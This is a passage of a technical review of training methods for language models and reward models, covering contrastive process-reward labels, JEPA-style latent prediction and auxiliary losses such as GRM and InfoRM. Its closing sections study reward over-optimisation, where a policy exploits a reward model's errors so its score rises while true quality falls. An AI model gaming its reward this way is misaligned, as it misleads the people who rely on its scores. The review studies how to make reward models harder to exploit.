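$$r_i = \log \frac{p(A \mid q, s_i)}{p(A \mid q)} - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \frac{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q, s_i)}{p(\tilde{A}_m \mid q)}$$

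If a step doubles the probability of the correct answer and halves the probability of the only wrong answer, its label is $\log 2 + \log 2$, or about 1.39.

The first term has the same form as the ideal critic in contrastive RL, with the answer as the goal. A control agent has to learn this ratio by classification because it cannot compute the probability of a future camera image. A language model can compute this kind of ratio directly because it assigns a probability to any piece of text. Lee and colleagues' method uses no contrastive loss on hidden states, but in this respect it is closer to the original theory than the Scale AI reward model is.

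The important difference between the two ratios is that the language model gives the probability of stating the answer immediately after the step, whereas a Q-function would give the probability of reaching it after more work. A good first step in a long solution may hardly change the probability of stating the answer immediately. Lee and colleagues found the labels for early steps noisy and also tested a version that uses a Monte Carlo label for the first step. Their theoretical justification is less convincing because they derive the label as an approximation to a divergence between two distributions over answers. A divergence is never negative, but a step towards a wrong answer should get a negative label.

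They labelled 80,000 solutions with an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and trained a 4-billion-parameter process reward model on those labels. Labelling took 84% less time and 98% fewer generated tokens than Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations per step. The reward model had about the same AUROC as one trained on the Monte Carlo labels (0.765 against 0.759) and scored much higher on PRMBench, a test of finding faulty steps (58.8 against 38.8). Using a Monte Carlo label for the first step raised the PRMBench score to 60.7 but roughly doubled the labelling time.

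Nobody has compared training on these labels with the Scale AI loss on the same data. But a reward model can learn to judge individual steps from ordinary training on these cheap labels, which weakens the case for a special loss on its representations.

### When an instruction is the goal

Contrastive RL has been more successful with language in robotics, where an instruction can replace the goal state. *PRTS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. The training starts from a pretrained 4-billion-parameter model for images and text and continues on 167 billion tokens, mostly from robot demonstrations and questions about images. This further training adds a contrastive loss to the usual imitation of the demonstrated actions.

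The loss has two halves. In one, the network sees a moment from a demonstration and has to pick out the matching instruction from those of other tasks. As Zhang and colleagues point out, this mainly teaches the network to recognise the task and leaves out progress, which is the Sokoban problem again. The other half starts from an instruction and asks which moments in the batch belong to it. The target gives more weight to moments near the end of a demonstration. For moment $j$, at time $t_j$ in a demonstration of length $T_j$, the weight is

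$$q_j = \frac{\gamma^{T_j - t_j}}{\sum_{j'} \gamma^{T_{j'} - t_{j'}}}$$

where the sum covers all moments in the batch from the same task. The network now has to tell early moments of a task from late ones, so recognising the scene is no longer enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that the ideal score equals the log-probability of reaching the goal plus a constant that depends on the instruction. The proof assumes that the demonstrator always succeeds, which makes this probability just another way of writing how many steps are left.

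They also trained the same model on the same data without the contrastive loss. After identical fine-tuning on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks, the models had these success rates:

| Test | Without contrastive loss | With contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, standard tasks | 97.8% | 98.4% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changes such as new camera angles, lighting or starting poses | 76.5% | 81.4% |
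| LIBERO-Pro, with changes such as swapped objects or new instructions | 53.8% | 58.8% |

The standard tasks left little room for improvement, but the gains of about 5 points on the altered tasks are convincing. Success rose from 56% to 72% when the robot started in an unfamiliar pose, and from 20% to 32% when the robot was told to do something new in a familiar scene, but it fell by 2 points when the objects' appearance changed.

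The language experiments lack this comparison. The signal comes only from time and the match between instruction and demonstration, the baseline has the same data, and the evaluation measures how well the policy acts. The comparison also shows that a large pretrained network can still benefit from a temporal contrastive loss. However, the robot's movements were probably new to a network pretrained on images and text, whereas a language reward model has already learned much about how texts continue.

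A second robotics study suggests that simple losses may be enough. Roy, Barbeau and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Learning Objectives of Vision-Language Reward Models*, compared several published losses for models that score how well an image matches an instruction. Earlier comparisons had mixed different networks and datasets, so Roy and colleagues gave every loss the same pretrained network and the same 132 demonstrations. They added a simple baseline, the triplet loss, which only requires a later image to match the instruction better than an earlier one does:

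$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; S(v, x_i) - S(v, x_j) + \alpha\big), \qquad i < j$$

Here $v$ is the instruction, $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the earlier and later images, $S$ is their similarity, and $\alpha$ is a margin. On three tasks absent from training, the models had to pick which of two moments had the higher true reward. The model trained with the triplet loss was right 68.9% of the time. R3M, which combines two temporal contrastive losses, reached 66.4%, and LIV, built around a goal-conditioned value objective, reached 52.1%, close to chance.

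The lead over R3M is small for a test with three tasks, and LIV was unstable enough to need a different learning rate. Roy and colleagues also did not train policies with these rewards. On the hardest task, opening a door, none of the losses reliably tracked an expert's progress. Even so, the more elaborate temporal losses had no advantage when the data and network were the same.

The triplet loss is close to the Bradley-Terry loss, with "later" in place of "preferred". For language, the corresponding baseline would truncate both responses in a preference pair at a random point and train the reward model to rank the fragments. This would apply the preference labels to unfinished text without a contrastive term. A temporal contrastive loss for reward models should have to outperform this baseline.

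## Predicting the representation of later or missing text

Contrastive losses depend on good negatives, which are hard to find for text because a random one usually differs in topic and is too easy to tell apart. Self-predictive methods need no negatives. They train a network to predict the representation of a later state, or of a hidden part of the input, from the data it is given. In control, this works about as well as contrastive learning. A text model trained with this loss alone learned nothing useful. Adding the loss has helped language models that keep next-token prediction as their main loss, but mostly on small or narrow tasks.

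### Prediction without negatives

A self-predictive agent uses three networks. The encoder $\phi$ turns the current state into a representation. The predictor $g$ takes that representation and the action and predicts the next representation. The target encoder $\bar\phi$ computes what the prediction has to match:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\| g(\phi(s_t), a_t) - \bar\phi(s_{t+1}) \big\|^2\Big]$$

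MR.Q's loss on the next representation is of this type. The danger is representation collapse, in which the main and target encoders give every state the same vector. The loss is then zero, but the representation is useless. Training sends no gradient through the target, and the target encoder is a slow-moving average of the main encoder. Both measures are meant to make collapse less likely, but nothing in the formula rules it out.

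Predicting only one step ahead captures little about where an agent is heading. *Self-Predictive Representations for Combinatorial Generalization in Behavioral Cloning* (Lawson, Hugessen and colleagues, 2025) introduces BYOL-γ, which instead predicts the representation of the state at a random later time, drawn as in contrastive RL. The method is named after Bootstrap Your Own Latent, an image-recognition method. Under squared error, the best prediction is the average representation of that future state, which is the vector of successor features multiplied by $1-\gamma$. BYOL-γ thus approximates Dayan's successor representation without negative examples or temporal-difference learning. The proof assumes linear networks, a finite number of states, and transitions that are equally likely in both directions. Text violates the last assumption because a model can append tokens but not remove them.

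Lawson and colleagues added the loss to behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded actions. Most of their eight tasks were simulated mazes. In these, each recording covered a short stretch, and reaching the test goals required joining several stretches.

| Auxiliary loss added to behavioural cloning | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| Self-prediction, one step ahead | 26% |
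| Temporal contrastive loss | 27% |
| Forward-backward loss | 32% |
| BYOL-γ | 35% |

They tuned the weight of each auxiliary loss separately for every task, which gave those losses an advantage over plain cloning. But the one-step loss had the same advantage and gained nothing on average, so the longer horizon probably matters.

Collapse also occurs in control. Jajoo, Sikchi and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction Is a Strong Baseline for Behavioral Foundation Models*, trained an encoder without any reward by predicting representations up to five steps ahead. The agent later had to express many different rewards as linear functions of these features, so it needed features that were as varied as possible. Even with the slow target encoder and no gradient through the target, the representations of different states grew more alike during training. The researchers cured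 this with an orthogonality term,

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \big\| \mathbb{E}[\phi(s)\phi(s)^\top] - I \big\|_F^2$$

which is smallest when the features are equally large on average and do not duplicate each other. A weight of only 0.01 was enough to stop the drift and raise the agent's returns. With this term, the simple loss was competitive with more complicated methods on most tasks, although there were exceptions. On a task where a simulated walker has to do flips, it scored 493 and the forward-backward method 977.

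### Why an average can be a bad target

Self-predictive agents belong to a family called joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs). The best-known image version, I-JEPA, hides blocks of a picture and predicts their representations from the visible part. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (Dinh and Vo, 2026) argues that the same method has not become standard for text because of squared error.

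Let $c$ be the visible context, $z$ the representation of the hidden part, $\hat z$ the prediction, and $\bar z(c) = \mathbb{E}[z \mid c]$ the average of $z$ over everything that could fill the gap. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat z - z\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|\hat z - \bar z(c)\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|z - \bar z(c)\|^2$$

The first part is reducible error, which is zero if the network predicts the average. The second is irreducible variance, which remains because the context does not determine what is missing.

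In the sentence "By morning the fever had ___", the missing word might be "risen" or "fallen" with equal probability. If the encoder gives these words the opposite vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, a network that always predicts "risen" has a loss of 0 half the time and 4 the other half, or 2 on average. Predicting $(0, 0)$ always gives a loss of 1, so it is the better choice, although it represents neither word. A language model avoids this problem because it can give each word a probability of 50%. Worse, the encoder can reduce the loss by shrinking the two vectors to $(0.1, 0)$ and $(-0.1, 0)$. The loss then falls from 1 to 0.01, but the representation loses most of the difference between a rising and a falling fever.

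Dinh and Vo argue that this dilemma mostly doesn't arise for images, because neighbouring patches restrict what a hidden patch can contain. The remaining uncertainty is about texture and fine detail, so the average is still a sensible target.

The algebra is right, but it doesn't show that prediction must fail on text. BYOL-γ is designed to predict an average, even though the places an agent might reach in a maze can also lie in opposite directions. An average also keeps whatever the possible fillings have in common. A realistic encoder would record that both missing words describe a change in temperature, and the average of their vectors would keep that information. One attraction of a JEPA is that it discards unpredictable details. The account of collapse is even less rigorous. Training holds the target fixed at each step, so the variance term has no gradient. The target vectors can shrink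 only later, as the target encoder follows the main one, and experiments are needed to determine whether they do.

### The text model that collapsed

Dinh and Vo built a text version, T-JEPA. They trained it on 100,000 English sentences and trained I-JEPA on 100,000 photographs. In each sentence, they hid one to five stretches of one to five tokens, and T-JEPA's only training objective was to predict the representations of the hidden text.

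They estimated predictability by testing how well the context picks out its own target from a queue of 2,048 candidates. Perfect matching would give about 7.6 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). T-JEPA's estimate stayed below 0.35 nats, while I-JEPA's rose steadily. At step 9,340, T-JEPA's training became unstable and its loss on held-out sentences rose sharply. The effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions the representations use, had been about 4.66 on held-out data since step 2,000. After a brief spike, it fell to 1.57, and the representations of nearly all sentences ended up pointing in the same direction.

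In a larger run, Dinh and Vo compared several methods on 3 million sentences with the same training budget. BERT, the standard masked language model, learns to predict the hidden tokens themselves. Barlow Twins and BYOL train a network to give matching representations to two versions of a sentence, with words either hidden in both versions or replaced in one. Dinh and Vo then froze each network and used its features to classify film reviews as positive or negative (IMDB) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (SNLI).

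| Training method | IMDB accuracy | SNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 81.9% | 59.7% |
| Barlow Twins, hidden words | 64.3% | 45.6% |
| BYOL, replaced words | 61.8% | 44.0% |
| BYOL, hidden words | 50.2% | 34.3% |
| T-JEPA | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Chance | 50% | 33.3% |

The two BYOL rows are the best evidence for the theory. BYOL did fairly well when other plausible words replaced the originals but failed when words were missing. Barlow Twins, however, still worked with missing words. Its loss penalises features that duplicate each other, much as the orthogonality term does in control, so ambiguity alone does not force a collapse.

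Other parts of the evidence are weaker. I-JEPA's effective rank was only 4.7 to 4.85, hardly higher than T-JEPA's before the collapse, so by this measure the successful model's representation was hardly richer. The variance estimates for text and images also aren't comparable, because the researchers filled the gap in the text with different words but added noise to the same picture, which does little to measure what else could have been behind the mask. Even so, the two estimates were close for several thousand steps before I-JEPA's dropped.

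Dinh and Vo also say that predictability fails before the representations collapse, but their five repeat runs fit this order badly. Effective rank was very low for the first five epochs of those runs, and the average similarity between sentences stayed near its maximum almost throughout. The representations may therefore have been nearly collapsed before there was anything to predict.

Training choices probably contributed to the collapse. The learning rate rose for the first 10 of 15 epochs, and training became unstable in about the seventh, when the rate was already several times higher than in the larger run. Dinh and Vo chose this long warmup to slow the collapse enough to observe it, and they report that shorter warmups brought it on sooner. The larger run also failed, at a peak rate ten times lower, so a high learning rate can't be the whole explanation. But both runs used fairly small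 networks and little data, and neither included a loss term to prevent collapse. Dinh and Vo discuss one such term, SIGReg, which spreads representations evenly in all directions. They prove that it would prevent collapse but would not guarantee that the context predicts the target, and they leave testing it to future work.

*data2vec* (2022) is an older counterexample. It predicts representations of masked input rather than tokens, and the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) describes its results on language as competitive. Dinh and Vo mention data2vec as a precursor but did not run it. Their experiment is therefore good evidence that the plain image recipe fails on masked text, but much weaker evidence that prediction in representation space must fail there.

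### Keeping token prediction as the main loss

A language model under post-training can keep its token loss, which stops it from giving "risen" and "fallen" the same representation, because it has to predict different words after each. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2025), in *LLM-JEPA*, add latent prediction to that loss. Their training data come in pairs that express the same thing in two ways, such as an English description and the regular expression (a formal search pattern) that implements it:

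$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{token}} + \lambda\, d\big(\mathrm{Pred}(\mathrm{Enc}(\text{text})),\, \mathrm{Enc}(\text{code})\big)$$

$\mathrm{Enc}$ is the last hidden state of the sequence, and $d$ is a distance based on cosine similarity. The predictor is the language model itself, which processes up to four extra tokens after the description. An attention mask prevents the description and the code from attending to each other. Few sensible regular expressions fit a given description, so the target is much less ambiguous than a missing word.

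In one comparison, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote the correct expression 51.95% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.10% with the extra loss. The token loss was about the same in both runs, so the improvement did not come from better next-token prediction on the training data. Huang and colleagues also report gains on school mathematics and database queries, across four model families and sizes up to 8 billion parameters. They tuned the learning rate for the baseline, then tried twenty settings of the new loss. This extra tuning favours their method somewhat, but not enough to explain a gap of 19 points.

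They also trained the same architecture from random weights on the regular expressions, and adding the JEPA loss raised accuracy from 54.38% to 60.59%. They call this pretraining, but the dataset is tiny, and they counted an answer as correct if it began with the right expression. In a better test, they pretrained models on groups of paraphrases with and without the JEPA loss, then fine-tuned them on film and restaurant reviews without it. The model pretrained with the loss did better, which suggests that the loss had improved the representation.

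Without the token loss, accuracy on writing regular expressions drops to zero. Dinh and Vo cite this as support for their theory, but it's weak evidence because nothing else in the training teaches the model to write them. DLLM-JEPA, a diffusion language model they discuss, is more relevant. It fills in masked text and gets its two views by masking the same input differently. Adding a JEPA loss to its token loss raised accuracy on GSM8K from 39.5% to 44.9% with no worked examples in the prompt, and from 42.6% to 61.3% with four, so masking evidently doesn't rule out gains if the token loss is kept.

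The need for paired data limits LLM-JEPA to a few kinds of task. Huang, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *Semantic Tube Prediction*, remove it by assuming that a model's hidden states follow a nearly straight path through a sentence. They pick three random positions $s < r < t$ and penalise bends in the path:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{STP}} = 1 - \cos(h_t - h_r,\; h_r - h_s)$$

On the regular-expression data, this matched ordinary fine-tuning while using one sixteenth of the examples. The abstract says that the result violates the scaling laws relating data to performance, but one narrow dataset is weak evidence for that. The loss has no predictor or target encoder, so it keeps little of the control method. *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026) applies the idea to the steps of a model's reasoning and states that its method is not a JEPA.

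Does closer agreement between the two representations make the answers better? Pu, Fan and Lian (2026), in *ER-JEPA*, found that LLM-JEPA went on making mistakes after its JEPA loss had levelled off, even on examples where the cosine similarity was close to 1. It also lost some answers that it had previously got right. Their remedy is experience replay, an old technique from RL in which training returns to stored examples. If $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the LLM-JEPA loss on the current batch and $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$ the same loss on stored pairs, the total is

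$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{new}} + \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{replay}}$$

With the same 1-billion-parameter model, ER-JEPA beat LLM-JEPA on school mathematics, database queries, open-domain questions and two sets of regular expressions. With equal training compute, it got 83.65% of one of those sets right, against 68.75% for LLM-JEPA.

Most of this improvement does not seem to depend on old examples. When Pu and colleagues applied the replay loss to examples from the current batch instead, accuracy was still about 81.2%. The gain may not depend much on latent prediction either. ER-JEPA was more accurate than LLM-JEPA even though its representations matched slightly less closely, so the experiment is better evidence for replay than for JEPA. None of the main comparisons adds replay to ordinary fine-tuning, which would test whether the gain requires latent prediction.

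*ULME* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) returns to a contrastive loss. It trains one model both to answer questions and to produce embeddings, which are vectors that a search system compares to find relevant documents. The method inserts four learned tokens between the question and the answer, and trains the hidden state at the last of them to match the average hidden state over the answer. This predictive loss is InfoNCE, as in CURL, with the other answers in the batch as negatives and no gradient flowing through the answers. Giving every question the same vector no longer works, because that vector couldn't distinguish the right answer from the others. Ambiguity remains a problem, since one vector cannot point towards two opposite answers. The full objective adds a contrastive loss between questions and relevant documents and the usual token loss on the answer.

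ULME scored 3.3 to 4.1 points higher than the best earlier method on MTEB, a collection of 41 embedding tasks, with Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Liu and colleagues took the competitors' scores from another paper, so differences in training data may account for some of the lead. Their ablation on a 7-billion-parameter model is more informative:

| Training losses | Ten embedding tasks | General knowledge (MMLU) | School mathematics (GSM8K) |
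|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 63.8 | 76.5 | 90.0 |
| Without the predictive loss | 60.2 | 76.4 | 89.9 |

The predictive loss clearly improved the embeddings but had practically no effect on the answers. In the main results, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 91.2% on GSM8K before training, 89.5% after ULME, and 78.6% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same reasoning data. ULME therefore avoided most of the damage from ordinary fine-tuning but did not improve the model's mathematics.

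### Giving the predictor the next token

T-JEPA differs from the control method in a way that Dinh and Vo do not stress. A robot's predictor receives the action and only has to predict its consequences. In text the action is the next token, and T-JEPA's predictor does not receive the missing tokens, so it has to predict the outcome without knowing the action.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, put the action back. Their method, NextLat, trains a small network $g$ to predict the language model's next hidden state from the current one and the next token:

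$$\hat h_{t+1} = g(h_t, x_{t+1})$$

If the text continues with "risen", the predictor is given that word and has to produce the state that follows it. The next state is then completely determined, so the predictor doesn't have to average over possible continuations. If the next words come from a tool or a web page, the model did not generate them, and predicting them is a different task. The training loss compares $\hat h_{t+1}$ with the true $h_{t+1}$, and the next-token probabilities that the two states imply. Training keeps the usual token loss, no gradient flows through the targets, and the developer can discard $g$ afterward.

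Predicting a state that is already determined can still be useful because $g$ receives only one vector, whereas the language model can attend to all the preceding text. Suppose the first line of a story mentions that the key is in the drawer. An ordinary transformer can retrieve this fact from that line when a character needs the key, so the hidden states in between need not contain it. NextLat's predictor has no access to earlier tokens, so every state has to carry the fact forward. Teoh and colleagues prove that if the next-token probabilities and the predicted states are both exact, each $h_t$ contains everything in the past that matters for predicting the future. Control theorists call such a summary a belief state.

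The main alternative is multi-token prediction, which trains the model to predict several future tokens at once. It also avoids the averaging problem because it predicts probabilities. Teoh and colleagues compared both methods with ordinary training on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, and in pretraining a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of web text. The horizon is the number of steps ahead that the extra loss covers.

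| Measure | Next token only | Multi-token prediction | NextLat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown accuracy, horizon 1 | 33.1% | 39.2% | 54.8% |
| Countdown accuracy, horizon 8 | 33.1% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Pretraining, horizon 2: average accuracy on eight benchmarks | 58.8% | 58.7% | 59.2% |
| Pretraining, horizon 2: perplexity on similar web text (lower is better) | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Pretraining, horizon 2: speed of text generation | 1 | 1.7 | 2.4 to 3.3 |

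On Countdown, NextLat has a large advantage at horizon 1, but multi-token prediction nearly catches up when it predicts eight tokens ahead. NextLat also solved almost all of a set of graph puzzles designed to make next-token training fail. Both results come from small models trained from scratch on one kind of problem. In general pretraining, the accuracy gain is only 0.4 points, with slightly worse perplexity, and there is no gain at horizon 1. Teoh and colleagues call the improvement modest and suggest that larger models might show more. The gain in speed is much clearer. The small network drafts several tokens by building on its own predicted states, and the full model then checks them all at once.

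NextLat also makes it harder to diagnose collapse from rank, because low rank is a bad sign only if the lost directions contained something useful. In a model trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, NextLat reduced the effective rank of the hidden states from 160 to 53, while the share of valid routes rose from 97.0% to 98.7%. A street map has only a few thousand intersections, so the compact representation was probably closer to the map's true structure.

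*Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) also uses NextLat's losses to pretrain language models, but on limited data. LLM-JEPA, ER-JEPA and ULME improved results when fine-tuning on examples. None of these experiments used RL, so there is no evidence yet that latent prediction helps a language model earn more reward, as it does for a control agent. NextLat would be easy to test this way, because sampling responses during critic-free RL already produces the hidden states and tokens that its loss needs. Latent prediction would be harder to apply to a reward model, which is usually trained with the Bradley-Terry loss instead of a token loss. The reward model would therefore lack the protection that the token loss gave the successful language models and that T-JEPA did not have.

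## Auxiliary losses that preserve a reward model's pretrained features

Developers normally remove a language model's token-output layer when they turn it into a reward model, because a reward model has to produce a score instead of text. If they keep the layer, they can add an auxiliary loss on its token outputs, to stop preference training from degrading the good representation the model learned in pretraining. In control, an auxiliary loss usually builds a representation that the agent lacks. The token loss worked well on the reward models of 2024, particularly with little data, but better preference data seem to have brought much larger gains since then.

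### What a random output layer does to good features

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the usual recipe for a reward model. Take the language model after fine-tuning on examples, remove its last layer, and train the rest to output a single number. The new output layer, called the reward head, normally starts with random weights $u$. If the head is linear, the reward is $r = u^\top h$, where $h$ is the hidden state at the end of the response. The gradients of the Bradley-Terry loss for the preferred and dispreferred responses are then

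$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial h^w} = -\sigma(r^l - r^w)\, u, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}}{\partial h^l} = \sigma(r^l - r^w)\, u$$

At the start of training, the two rewards are about equal, so the factor in front of $u$ is about one half. Training pushes the hidden states of preferred responses along $u$ and those of dispreferred responses in the opposite direction, even though $u$ is arbitrary and not yet related to quality. The network may therefore change its features to suit a random head before the head has learned to use the existing ones. The features of texts unlike the training data may not change in the same way, and the head will then misjudge those texts.

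A reward model's accuracy on new responses depends heavily on its pretrained features. Razin and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a log-ratio reward can fit its training pairs perfectly and still rank new responses at chance, while a linear head on the hidden states can rank them correctly.

### Keeping the token-output layer

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original token-output layer alongside the reward head. Both layers read the same hidden states. Their method, GRM (for generalizable reward model), minimises

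$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}} + \alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$$

with $\alpha$ at only 0.01, or 0.001 if the reward head is linear. They tried three text losses. One is the DPO loss, computed from the token-output layer's probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\Big)\Big]$$

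Another leaves out $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which saves the memory that a reference model would take up. The simplest, which they call SFT regularisation after supervised fine-tuning, uses only the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log \pi(y_w \mid x)\big)\big]$$

This formula amounts to ordinary next-token training. If a response has a log-probability of −100 and $\beta$ is 0.1, the loss is $-\log \sigma(-10)$, which is almost exactly 10, or $\beta$ times the ordinary token loss. The ordinary loss with a tenth of the weight should therefore have the same effect. Yang and colleagues tried this, and when they trained on 400,000 pairs, the scores were within half a point of the original's.

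They arrive at these losses by training the reward model against an adversarial policy:

$$\min_\theta \Big\{ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}(\theta) + c\, \max_\pi J(\theta, \pi) \Big\}$$

Here $J$ is the RLHF objective with its KL penalty, and $c$ weights the adversary. Substituting the exact solution for the best policy turns the second term into a token loss on preferred responses, provided their rewards average zero. But the policy in that loss is the one implied by the reward, and computing it would require a sum over all possible responses. Yang and colleagues replace it with a separate token-output layer, which shares hidden states with the reward head but whose policy need not match the one the reward implies. The derivation therefore suggests which losses to try, but experiments must test whether they make a reward model robust.

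### Familiar and unfamiliar data

The reward models in the main experiments started from Gemma 2B, a small instruction-tuned model, and were trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large preference collection. The familiar test uses other pairs from that collection. The two unfamiliar tests are HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and human judgements of answers to the MT-Bench questions. All figures are percentages of pairs ranked correctly. GRM uses the SFT loss.

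| Training pairs | Method | Familiar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen network, new head only | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Ordinary reward model | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0 | 71.9 | 69.8 |
| 40,000 | Frozen network, new head only | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Ordinary reward model | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 40,000 | Ensemble of three reward models | 69.9 | 72.2 | 71.1 |
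| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5 | 78.7 | 73.0 |
| 400,000 | Frozen network, new head only | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Ordinary reward model | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |
| 400,000 | Ensemble of three reward models | 72.8 | 76.8 | 73.7 |
| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2 | 79.8 | 73.4 |

GRM beat the ordinary reward model on every test, usually by a wider margin on unfamiliar data. When trained on 40,000 pairs, it did better on both tests with unfamiliar data than the ordinary model trained on 400,000. It also matched or beat the ensemble on nearly every test, although the ensemble takes three times as much compute to train.

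The evidence that the random head caused the problem is weaker. If fine-tuning damages good features, a frozen network should do better on unfamiliar data. Yang and colleagues describe the frozen model as better on such data generally, but with 8,000 pairs it was 3.7 points ahead on HHH-Alignment and only level on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs or more, fine-tuning beat freezing on every test, yet GRM's advantage on HHH-Alignment was about as large with 400,000 pairs as with 8,000. So the text loss probably does more than undo early damage. Yang and colleagues also did not test the most direct remedy, which is to train the head alone first and then unfreeze the rest of the network. If that closed the gap with GRM, the text loss would be unnecessary.

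Their comparison of text losses helps to explain the gain. With 40,000 pairs, the SFT loss scored 78.7 on HHH-Alignment, the reference-free loss 76.6 and the DPO loss 71.6. The DPO loss uses the preference labels a second time, so the gain evidently does not come from reusing the labels. Another variant computed the token loss on web pages, papers and books, which contain no information about preferences. This variant did as well as GRM with 400,000 pairs. With 40,000, it gave half of GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment and nearly all of it on MT-Bench. This is the best evidence that preserving general knowledge of text matters, and that training on good responses also helps when data are scarce.

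On RewardBench, which tests chat, safety and reasoning, the gain again depended on the amount of data. GRM raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's score from 76.3 to 79.5 with 400,000 pairs and from 68.2 to 78.3 with 40,000. But three fifths of the larger gain came from the reasoning category, where scores were erratic. Two models, each trained with a simple change to the ordinary loss, scored 43.6 and 79.7 there. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 reward model gives a fairer indication of what GRM adds to a well-trained model. Its score rose from 84.7 to 87.0 with the same base model and training data.

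### Pretraining text in the policy's objective

InstructGPT had used ordinary text in this way two years earlier, but on the policy. RL against the reward model had lowered its scores on public language benchmarks, so OpenAI added a pretraining term to the RLHF objective $J$:

$$J(\theta, \pi) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathrm{pretraining}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Each update combines the RL gradient with an ordinary language-modelling gradient on pretraining text. The KL penalty limits changes to the policy only on the prompts used in RL, whereas the pretraining term also covers text that isn't used in RL.

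OpenAI included the pretraining term in the standard InstructGPT recipe to preserve abilities that the reward did not measure. Annotators preferred the 175-billion-parameter version to GPT-3 85% of the time, but the InstructGPT paper reports that the term made little difference to their preferences, and that larger models trained with it did slightly worse on prompts written for GPT-3. In GRM, preserving the old features also made the reward model better at its own task.

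### Over-optimisation

When a policy exploits a reward model's errors, its reward score keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, or reward hacking. To measure it without thousands of human judgements, researchers use a large "gold" reward model in place of human raters. The gold model labels the training pairs for a smaller proxy reward model, the policy optimises the proxy's score, and the gold model then scores the policy's responses.

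Yang and colleagues trained proxy reward models on 20,000 pairs labelled by a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In best-of-$n$ selection, where the proxy picks one of up to 405 responses, a 7-billion-parameter GRM reached an average gold score of about 1.5 and the ordinary reward model about 0.5. The difference was clearer under PPO. With the ordinary reward model, the gold score started to fall early in training while the proxy score rose, but with GRM both rose. GPT-4o then compared the final policies on 100 prompts. With 2-billion-parameter reward models, it preferred the policy trained with GRM 68% of the time and the one trained with the ordinary model 27% of the time. With the larger reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

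However, the PPO runs had no KL penalty, which developers normally use to prevent over-optimisation. Leaving it out makes over-optimisation easy to see. The experiment shows that GRM is harder to exploit, but not how much of this benefit would remain with a well-tuned penalty.

### Throwing information away

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, attack over-optimisation from the opposite side. They blame it on reward models that pick up features irrelevant to human preference, such as length, and they force the representation to discard as much as it can. The network turns each response into a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$ for each of, say, 128 numbers, and draws a noisy vector $s$ from that distribution. A small network $g$ computes the reward from $s$. The loss is

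$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(g(s^w) - g(s^l)\big) + \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w, y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_y, \tau_y^2)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, 1)\big)$$

The KL term creates an information bottleneck by penalizing the information each number carries about the response. A number with $\mu = 0$ and $\tau = 1$ for every response is noise and adds no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 carries some information about the response and adds about 2.3 to the penalty. Training will keep that information only if it improves preference prediction enough to offset the penalty.

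The argument does not fully account for length. If annotators tended to choose longer responses, length helps predict their choices, so the bottleneck would not necessarily remove it. Policies trained with InfoRM still wrote shorter responses than those trained with an ordinary reward model, perhaps because length was redundant once the representation contained better predictors.

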